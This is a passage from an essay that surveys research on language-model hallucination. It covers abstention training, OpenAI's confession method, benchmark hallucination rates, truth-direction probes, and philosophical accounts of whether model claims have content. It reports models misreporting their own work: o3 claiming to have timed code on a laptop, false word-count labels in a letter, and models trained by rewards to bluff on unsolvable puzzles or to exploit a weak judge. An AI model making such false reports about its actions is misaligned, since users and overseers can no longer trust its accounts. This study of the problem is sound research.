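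Zhai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first on worked examples from several subjects and then with these rewards. The share of unanswerable questions it refused rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share for which it also gave the right reason rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2% and 46.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. When they left the unanswerable questions out of the reward training, accuracy was 67.5%, but the model refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions. This agrees with what Song and colleagues found.

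The model learned to explain why questions were unanswerable mostly by imitating worked examples, and the rewards refined that skill. Without the reward for explanations, it still gave the right reason for 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with only 8.5% without the worked examples.

"The problem doesn't define *y*" is a claim about the problem, and the second model checks it. This training therefore extends checking to statements about what information the trained model was given, but not to statements about what it did with that information.

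### Admitting a shortcut

OpenAI has tried to reward models for reporting honestly on their own conduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method. The model first answers the user and is then prompted for a *confession*, a report that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

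In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence with a number in brackets, as if it had counted. The third sentence is labeled 12 but has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not complied. The labels are false reports about the model's own work, much like "I timed this code on my laptop", and the reasoning suggests that the model had information that the labels might be wrong.

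OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Those cases would be about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, but 44% if it did so a tenth of the time. OpenAI says that the model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves, which suggests the lower figure. It also says that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for instance about an ambiguous instruction, rather than an attempt to mislead.

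The judge doesn't need to be told whether the model really complied. According to OpenAI, this is because a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one that gets past the judge. In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate.

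This is encouraging, but it depends on the judge being able to recognise a good account. A judge can count the words in a letter. But if a model says that it ran a program twice and got the same result, a judge without a record of the program calls can only assess whether the story is plausible. o3's stories about its laptop were often plausible, except that o3 has no laptop. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, so a user who never sees the confession still gets the letter with the false counts.

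### Ten wrong answers, three rates

All these experiments used small models or special versions of large ones. The main evidence about the models people use is benchmark scores, which are easy to misread because each benchmark defines hallucination rate in its own way.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 40. Its wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 17% of the questions it attempted, and 20% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A second model answers 90 correctly, gets 10 wrong and never declines. Its wrong answers are also 10% of all questions, but 100% of those it didn't answer correctly. This last measure describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but doesn't show how often that happens.

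The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the last measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Besides the hallucination rate, the firm publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which covers a revised question set from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the second lowest, at 11%, and the highest net score, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46.

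If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's accuracy can be calculated from its hallucination rate and net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
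| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The figures are rounded.) The model that knows the most answers also guesses most of the time when it doesn't know. Fable is the better of the two only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Argon's rate is only 4%, but its net score is below the top three, so it can't have answered many more than 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have left about half of them without a full answer.

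News reports can easily confuse these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon less than half the rate on the firm's own page. The number may be Argon's. It is also close to Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions.

A very low rate can indicate a weak model. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly all the rest. By the same measure, o3's rate on OpenAI's questions about people would rise from 33% to about 80%, and o1's from 16% to about 30%.

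Kalai and colleagues had argued that models would keep guessing as long as the prominent tests rewarded it. Those tests have begun to change. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score it uses to rank models. Its version of a test of legal work now gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

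### Answers with sources

Short questions with one right answer are the easiest case. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search answers 95.1% of those in SimpleQA correctly. The paper's own test is meant to be closer to how people use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and code, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

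Except on coding questions, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge model looks up and reads the source. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims whose source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. For code, the judge checks each response as a whole for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, had a hallucination rate of about 60% from memory and about 30% with web search. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

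The figures look far worse than those for short questions, partly because the standard is different. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. In one example where the claim was also false, one model output described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but the paper says that the answers shouldn't change over time. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

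According to *HalluHard*'s website, models tend to abstain when asked about things that don't exist, but they struggle with obscure things that do. They have seen just enough about these for the question to seem answerable, and they fill in the details with whatever is most likely. Training on unanswerable problems, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, might not help with this, because questions about obscure things have answers.

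Invented sources also reach the courts, where the harm is obvious. By June 2026, Voss reports, a public tracker had counted 1,598 American court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Many more lawyers may have been using AI by then, so the increase doesn't show that models had become eight times as likely to invent a case.

### Do reasoning models still fabricate more?

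This no longer holds as a general claim about facts. When Artificial Analysis introduced its benchmark in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A year later the best was 54, although the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. The top models are reasoning models.

Comparisons of the same model with reasoning switched on and off show the same pattern, though the differences are small. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a fully specified artificial world. On its hardest tasks, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model with the lowest rate was o3, at 15.5%. Despite its false claims about having a laptop, o3 can evidently report accurately on a world described in its context.

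In Fan and colleagues' tests, more reasoning helped OpenAI's models but not DeepSeek's. It sometimes increased the risk, because the model wrote longer answers with more claims.

Both versions have had the same training, so the evidence on what training does comes from the small models. It points to the scoring rule as the cause. Song and colleagues' ordinary copies almost stopped refusing, and in *TruthRL* the copies that earned nothing for abstaining gave more wrong answers from memory. With a different rule, the same kind of training had the opposite effect. A developer who rewards only right answers should still expect more fabrication, whether or not the model reasons first.

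The question is still open for claims about a model's own actions. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and *HalluHard* counts invented functions but not invented runs of a program. Neither would detect a model that answered correctly but falsely added that it had timed the code on its laptop. The evidence that reasoning models make such claims more often still comes from OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models.

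## 2023 to 2026: looking inside models for a common signal of truth

If meaning extends from checked answers to unchecked claims through shared internal states, researchers should find states that a model uses in the same way for both. Most researchers have looked for a signal that marks a statement as true. A model could use such a signal for any subject, including both "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France."

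### How a truth probe works

A language model turns each token of a sentence into a long list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell from one such list whether the sentence was true. They gave the model 1,116 statements about cities and recorded the list for the full stop at the end of each, because by then the model has taken in the whole sentence. The probe estimates the chance that a statement is true as

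$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

where *h* is the recorded list minus the average list, and *w* contains one weight for each number. To get *w* · *h*, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates are high for true statements and low for false ones, and leaves the model itself alone. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible states, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

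AUROC, the usual score for a probe, is the chance that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A high score on new statements of the same kind is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, since it may have found something that merely accompanies truth in that collection. The next step is to test it on other kinds of statements without retraining it. In some early layers, the probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on its own kind but scored about 0 on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." It had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers handled both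 kinds.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers alter the model's internal state and see whether its output changes. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and replaced the part of its state that seemed to encode truth with one that seemed to encode falsehood (described in Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). If the model gives less probability to the right answer after this change, it was probably using that part of the state.

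### Early results

Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that worked across different topics and sentence structures, which supported the idea of a common signal. But the direction could differ between closely related groups of statements, such as plain and negated statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statements without a single feature for truth.

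In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model's own answer was right, and found that a probe trained on one set of questions generally failed on the others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, confirmed this with seven sets of questions, except that probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, worked on one another's questions. Probes for biology and for mathematics did not work on other subjects. A probe trained on six of the sets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set.

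These two groups studied whether a model registers that its own answer is wrong, whereas Marks and Tegmark studied how it judges statements somebody else wrote. A model that answers incorrectly often lacks the right answer, so its states may contain only signs of difficulty. Those signs could easily differ between a half-remembered name and an arithmetic slip, even if the model had a common signal for statements it can judge.

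### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for an internal state to count as a belief. The first is *accuracy*: what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true on questions where we would expect the model to be right. The second is *coherence*: if the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Earlier probes failed this condition when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to one set of common facts, and their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

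*Uniformity* requires that one way of reading the state works across different subjects. *Use* requires that the model draws on the state when it produces text. Suppose a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the model's state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

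Uniformity is the condition that matters most for unchecked claims. A researcher could establish accuracy, coherence and use within arithmetic and still know nothing about how the model represents history. If the model also represents truth the same way across subjects, she can train a probe on sums and apply it to claims whose truth she doesn't know. A model without this uniformity might still track the truth, with a separate signal for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single kind of state that served as belief in every subject.

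However, a uniform signal might not be a signal of truth. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is well settled, and these statements share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. The probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth. The same problem arose for "It rained" and "There is evidence that it rained".

### From sums to cities

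Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums, which are typical of what reward training checks, and applied it to statements about cities. This test is the closest to the one a defender of carry-over needs. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| One-step sums, with an instruction to judge them | Simple statements about cities, with the same kind of instruction | 1.00 |
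| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Other counts over five cities | 0.82 |

An example of a count over five cities is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." This is true, but the model has to count to determine that. A probe trained on two-step sums likewise scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

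So a probe transferred more easily from arithmetic to geography than from short sums to longer ones. Transfer depended on how hard the statements were, not on whether reward training typically checks their subject. On the hardest sums, the model may not have worked out the answer by the time it reached the full stop, which would leave little in its state for any probe to read. That can't be the whole explanation for the counts over five cities, because a probe trained on them reached 0.82.

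Poulis and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and so might turn one hard judgement into several easy ones. Their largest model also had only about nine billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, so results from small models may understate how uniform the signal is in large ones.

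### Frodo and the flattering answer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained only on statements like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could also sort statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" into true and false.

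This is a wide range, but the fiction result makes it harder to say what the probes detect. The statement about carrying a ring to Mordor is true only in the story. A signal that marks it the same way as a statement about the boiling point of water might track whether a claim agrees with reliable texts, which for most settled facts gives the same result as tracking whether it is true.

The probes did poorly at detecting flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at telling these apart. Ying and colleagues call the switches lies. But an expert's opinion is also evidence, so in some of these cases the model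 may have changed what it took to be true, and a truth probe shouldn't be expected to detect a lie in those cases.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their material, including the flattery, and it did well on everything. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on separate subjects fail to find it.

### One direction or several added together

A single probe can work on every subject even if the subjects share no signal. Suppose a model's states consisted of two numbers. For statements about sums, the state is (2, 0) if the statement is true and (−2, 0) if it is false. For statements about cities, it is (0, 2) if true and (0, −2) if false. A probe trained on sums uses the weights (1, 0), so it gives every statement about a city a score of 0 and can't tell the true ones from the false ones. A probe trained on both subjects can use the weights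 (1, 1), which give every true statement a score of 2 and every false one −2. This probe classifies every statement correctly, even though the first number marks truth only for sums and the second only for cities. If the model marked truth in a third subject with a third number, the probe would fail on that subject.

Azizian and colleagues found something like this pattern. They added together the weights of seven separate probes, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), and the resulting probe did about as well as one trained on all seven of their sets.

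Ying and colleagues' results from altering a smaller model also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of several. They pushed the model's states along different directions and measured the ratio between the probabilities it gave to the right answer and a wrong answer to a factual question. Directions specific to one subject raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio by only about 5% and 7%. One of their explanations is that the general direction combines specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. Another is that the general direction included flattery, which has little to do with answering trivia. If the first explanation is right, the model doesn't use the general direction, so that direction fails the condition of use and can't explain why the model's unchecked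 claims have content.

Researchers also compare directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports cosines no higher than 0.31, and mostly below 0.17, between directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five small models. Low cosines can make signals seem more separate than they are. A model's states vary mostly along a small number of directions, and two probes can differ along the many others, which lowers their cosine without affecting their outputs. Ying and colleagues found that a cosine giving more weight to the directions along which states vary most explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The failures that Azizian and colleagues observed are stronger evidence of separate signals than low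 cosines, because that team directly measured how well each probe did on other tasks.

### Before and after the rewards

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to bluff so they could see what rewards do to such a signal. The task was a logic puzzle. In a simple version, the model is told that *p*1 and *p*2 are true, that *p*3 follows from them together, and that *p*4 follows from *p*3, and is asked whether *p*4 can be derived. The answer is yes, but it would be no if *p*4 followed only from *p*6 and nothing supported *p*6.

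The model earned 1 point for answering "derivable" with a valid proof and 0.6 points for answering "derivable" without one, even if the puzzle was underivable. In one run, "underivable" earned 0.466 points if the model also correctly listed everything that could be derived. Before this training, its lists were correct 77% of the time, so a correct "underivable" would earn about 0.77 × 0.466 ≈ 0.36 points on average, much less than the 0.6 points for "derivable" without a proof. After 20 steps of training, the model still recognised 59% of the underivable puzzles as underivable, but after 40 steps it called all of them derivable.

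Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the model's states before the rewards began, and they applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. The probe still separated derivable from underivable puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable puzzles had risen, so at the original cutoff it classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable, in agreement with what the models wrote.

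The high AUROC shows that the bluffing models still had the information. It is less clear that they took their answers to be false, as the word "bluffing" suggests. Judging by how the puzzles rank, the models registered that some were underivable, but by the original cutoff, their states had moved most of the way towards the answer they gave. Altering the states might have helped to decide between these readings, but Bottman and Oblomkov only read them. They also tested only one three-billion-parameter model on one artificial task.

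Even so, the experiment separates checked from unchecked claims more cleanly than tests across subjects do. The answer "derivable" was checked when it came with a proof and rewarded without a check when it didn't. A single direction distinguished puzzles where "derivable" was true from those where it was false, even after the model stopped distinguishing them in its answers. The rewards can't have created that direction, because the probe had found it before they were introduced, in a model already trained to imitate correct solutions.

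A probe from before training could also fail because training had rotated the direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a tiny model with a version trained by rewards on school mathematics. The direction that separated mathematics problems from factual questions had changed considerably, with an average cosine of about 0.45 between old and new, but a new probe still separated the two groups perfectly. These probes distinguished types of question rather than truth from falsehood, and the questions' vocabulary alone separated them almost as well. But the result means that when an old probe fails, researchers should train a new one before concluding that the information is gone.

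Other comparisons cover all of post-training, not just rewards. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reports that the truthfulness direction in a finished model is very similar to the one in its pretrained version, and that researchers can use it to alter either model. Ying and colleagues found more change for flattery. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in two pretrained Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the finished versions.

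### Lost uncertainty and familiar names

A model might also have a common signal for whether it knows the answer, which would be useful for deciding when to abstain. Yao and colleagues had found lower accuracy in most models trained only with rewards or only by imitation. To look for such a signal, they trained probes on a model's state at the end of a TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that the probes did worse on reward-only and imitation-only models than on their ordinary counterparts, and better on models trained with both. They conclude that either stage alone destroys some of a model's information about its own uncertainty.

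If that is right, rewarding such a model for admitting ignorance would be harder, because the model would have less information to use. But the published numbers don't support the conclusion. Nine of the ten accuracies listed for the probes are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the models' own answers to TriviaQA. One is 15.5%, which can't indicate lost information, because reversing the probe's verdicts on a yes-or-no question would make it right 84.5% of the time. The table probably contains the wrong figures, and the correct ones are needed to support the claim.

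Anthropic's 2025 account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a mechanism that could cause confident errors even if the model has some information about what it knows. When a user asks about a person, features that favour "I can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress these default ones. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model said that Batkin played chess.

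The mechanism can go wrong without interference if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact asked for. Recognising the name suppresses the "I can't answer" response, so the model gives a plausible answer instead. This fits the *HalluHard* finding that models handle questions about things that don't exist better than questions about obscure things that do. The features for familiar names would count as a shared component, since they can affect answers about people whether or not training checked those answers. But they indicate whether the model has encountered the name, not whether the answer is true.

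### What a common signal would show

Suppose researchers found a signal that met all four conditions, and that a model used it in the same way for sums and for claims nobody had checked. Both kinds of claim would then share a component in the model, which is one of the things needed to argue that meaning extends to unchecked claims. It would also be harder to argue that the model evaluates sums but merely produces words about everything else.

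A common signal of truth wouldn't determine what the unchecked claims are about. A state that marks "The library is haunted" as true doesn't give "haunted" its meaning, just as a tick beside a sentence doesn't give the sentence its meaning. The model also needs states that represent the subject matter, and how those states get their content needs a separate explanation. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly set the question of grounding aside.

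The signal also wouldn't show that rewards gave any of these states their content. Ying and colleagues could apply probes across several kinds of truth in models that had only been pretrained. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar findings about reasoning. For instance, directions that control whether a model backtracks from a mistake exist before reward training, which mainly reshapes them and puts them to use. These findings suggest that the signal originates in human text, though rewards could still contribute to it later. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, probing can't settle whether they do, because a state's function depends on the model's training history as well as its final parameters.

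None of these studies compared how strongly a model relies on the signal before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, which would be a more direct experiment. If altering the signal changed the model's claims about other subjects much more after training than before, the rewards would at least have affected how the model uses the signal in claims nobody checks.

A model's reports about its own actions, such as "I timed this code on my laptop", would be a good test case, because researchers can look up which tools the model used. They could train a probe only on sums and see whether it ranks true reports above false ones. If it did, that would be strong evidence that a common signal of truth extends to these reports.

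## What fabrication shows about where truth conditions are fixed

The pattern of errors in language models may seem to settle the question about content without any probe. Models are mostly right where programs check them and often make things up elsewhere, so perhaps their words connect to the world only where there are checks. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model's claims get their truth conditions only from success.
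2. Training with verifiable rewards registers success only in the verified domain.
3. Outside that domain, models often fabricate.
4. So success gives their claims there no truth conditions.
5. So those claims have no truth conditions.

The conclusion contradicts step 3. A fabrication is a false statement, and only something with truth conditions can be false. If fallen leaves happened to form the words "TRAIN LATE" on a platform and the train came on time, the words would not be a false announcement. If the laptop sentence had no truth conditions, it would not be false either, and the argument would have no fabrications to start from.

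One could reword step 3 to say that models write strings that English speakers would call false. This removes the contradiction, but the argument then no longer needs the step, because steps 1 and 2 lead to the same conclusion about a model that is right about everything. Nobody rewarded that model's right answers outside the verified domain either. So the argument depends on the assumption that only rewarded successes fix content. Few success theorists would accept this. Whyte's principle counts actions that nobody performs, and Blackburn's version starts from parts of beliefs, which recur in beliefs nobody has tested.

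The argument also doesn't distinguish failing to meet a standard from having none. Somebody who looks for cookies in an empty cupboard fails because her belief is false. Her failure doesn't suggest that the belief was about nothing, since according to success semantics, its truth condition is the same condition that her search needed to succeed and that wasn't met.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) make a similar point about people who criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had never retrieved, and when she grew suspicious, it quoted lines she hadn't written. Anyone who calls these quotations hallucinated takes the output to make a claim about what her essays contain, so a critic can't complain that the output misquotes Guinzburg and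 also hold that it is meaningless.

### Whose falsehood is it?

The laptop sentence's falsity also doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, that the model has an internal state with the same truth conditions as the sentence. The sentence must have truth conditions to be false, but the falsity may belong only to the English sentence.

Stone and Stojnić show that what a sentence means can differ from what its speaker has in mind. A doctor looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He is thinking of his patient Mary, but she has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because his words were about Jane.

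Stone and Stojnić use such cases to resolve a conflict among three claims: that chatbot output is meaningful, that meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intention. They reject the second claim. Bender and her colleagues reject the first, and say instead that readers can't help interpreting the text as meaningful. Stone and Stojnić answer that this approach, taken far enough, may lead someone to conclude that all meaning, including that of human speech, is only what the audience reads into it.

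The doctor usually means what his words say, so his case shows only that a practised speaker's words can depart from his intentions on one occasion. It doesn't show that words have meaning when they come from something that never intends anything. Automatic signs at railway stations are a closer comparison, since nobody intends each announcement. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, engineers design such signs to turn data about trains into sentences, and nobody designed a chatbot's sentences in this way. Their case for chatbots therefore has to rest on the conventions of English. Those conventions seem enough for the laptop sentence, at least for its reader, because a user who relies on the reported timing is relying on what the words mean in English.

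Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything. Its sentences could therefore be false even if *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is right that transformers, the networks behind most language models, encode no objects, facts or truth conditions and only evaluate how likely each token is. But the task a network is trained on doesn't settle what it represents. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet its internal states encode the board. The evidence against the paper's view comes from experiments like the one on Othello-GPT, not from the fact that models write falsehoods.

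### How much error can content survive?

Even if a model's states have content where programs check its answers, frequent errors where no program checks them might count against the states having content there. Two philosophers who wrote about error in the 1970s and 1980s differ on this.

Ruth Millikan holds that a representation can usually fail at its function and still keep its content. Nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs, because the few that succeeded explain why sperm exist. The same can hold for an animal's alarm at a rustle in the grass. Suppose fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and always saves the animal, while staying put when a predator is there loses it the equivalent of 200 units. If 2% of rustles come from predators, 98 out of 100 alarms are false. But ignoring a rustle loses an average of 0.02 × 200 = 4 units, compared with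 1 for fleeing, so selection still favours the alarm because of the two cases in a hundred where it is right. On Millikan's theory, those cases give the alarm its content.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that on theories of this kind, what matters is how a state supports its function under the normal conditions in which selection favoured it. Here "normal" doesn't mean "usual", as the rustles show. The paper adds that a theory relying only on evolutionary history will have difficulty with language models, which didn't evolve. Millikan's principle applies to them only if training takes the place of evolution.

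Suppose that a model learns to use a code tool and acquires an internal state that marks that code has run. The state survives training because it helps the model use the tool's output at the right time. If the developers later remove the tool and the state still becomes active, it misrepresents what happened, even if it does so in every conversation. A high rate of fabrication is therefore no evidence that the state lacks content. But Millikan's principle preserves only content that a state already has. It doesn't give content to a state that training never selected for anything, or a function to a false report that becomes more common merely because it accompanies right answers.

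Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how wrong people could be about a thing while still thinking about it. In 1975 he discussed people in antiquity who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, and Davidson asked how certain it is that someone who believes none of this is thinking about the earth. On his view, an interpreter has to work out what people believe and what their words mean at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that they are right about a good deal. This is his *principle of charity*. If a stranger uses the word "dog" for nineteen cats and one dog, the interpreter should conclude that the word probably means something else, rather than that the stranger is nearly always wrong about dogs.

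This principle seems at first to cast doubt on whether unverified claims have content. Suppose 95% of a model's 1,000 claims about sums and code are true, but only 30% of its 3,000 claims about obscure people. Overall, 950 + 900 = 1,850 of its 4,000 claims are true, or about 46%. An interpreter who simply counts claims would find the model wrong more often than right.

But this count leaves out most of what the model gets right. If it invents a birthday for a minor novelist, it still treats her as a person who was born once, on a calendar date, before her first book came out. These truths make the claim an error about her birthday rather than about something else. Davidson later said that interpretation requires the right sort of agreement, not a certain amount. A model's fabrications usually come with plenty of the right sort. For instance, o3 could correctly explain what a laptop is and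 how to run Python on one.

Interpreters can also be too charitable. In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn discusses a proposal that people's true beliefs go with successful actions partly because interpreters must assign beliefs that make sense of what people do. He objects that this explains why interpreters will describe someone's behaviour as successful, but not why someone whose beliefs have those contents succeeds. A similar worry applies to a model if an interpreter chooses the meanings of its words to make it right. This worry doesn't arise for sums, because the program has the correct answer before the model writes anything. But nothing similar stops an interpreter from making the laptop sentence true by declaring that "my laptop" means a server in a data centre.

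Davidson and Millikan would disagree about a model that was wrong about everything in some subject. For Millikan, its states could still be about that subject if they had the right history, but for Davidson it would be unclear what they were about. The models people actually use mix invented details with a large amount of correct background, so neither principle supports concluding from fabrication that a model's states lack content.

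### Pretence, indifference and lies

The word "I" in the laptop sentence is more of a problem for an interpreter than "laptop". An interpreter who wants to make o3 mostly right could take "I" to refer to a character, since o3's stories about its laptop and phone calls could be true of a human adviser.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) say that a chatbot doesn't literally have beliefs or intentions but can play characters that have them. They compare it to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a role in advance. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with one another, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

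This suggests a test for sorting false statements. Shanahan and colleagues say that if a model is making something up, its replies will vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character but has incorrect information in its parameters, its replies will be much the same each time. A deceptive character's replies may also be stable, but will change with the audience. In their example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age and one who knows only its age. The dealer should lie to each customer only about what that customer doesn't know, so somebody who plays both customers can detect the lies.

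One could test the laptop sentence by regenerating the reply and checking whether it still names the 2021 MacBook Pro. If it names a different computer, the model is probably improvising. If it names the same one, the result is harder to interpret, because reward training tends to make a model's answers more alike even when the model has no information to base them on. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models without such training and say that its effect on the role-play picture is unclear.

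The sentence still has content on the role-play reading. When an actor says "I have killed the king", his line has to mean something for the audience to follow the play, even though he isn't confessing. The reading changes only whom the sentence is about, and it doesn't fit the whole sentence, because "this code" refers to the user's real program. If a fictional programmer reports that the program ran in 0.3 seconds, the user may buy a slower server because of it.

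On another reading, the model is indifferent to the truth rather than pretending. In 2024 Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT produces *bullshit* in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a student who bluffs about a book she hasn't read doesn't care whether what she says is true. This reading presupposes content even more clearly than the role-play reading does, because the student's remarks have to be about the book for her to be indifferent to whether they are true.

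Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the argument, partly by drawing on philosophical theories of function. One is Larry Wright's (1973), on which a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. This account suggests that indifference to truth varies among the internal states of a single model. If a state survived training because it made sums come out right, then getting sums right is its function, and the model isn't indifferent between 77 and 75. Whatever produces the laptop sentence may have no comparable function. Williams draws a related distinction between pretraining and training on human feedback, which, unlike pretraining, can select against answers *because* they are false or unhelpful. It is therefore too coarse to call everything a chatbot writes indifferent to truth.

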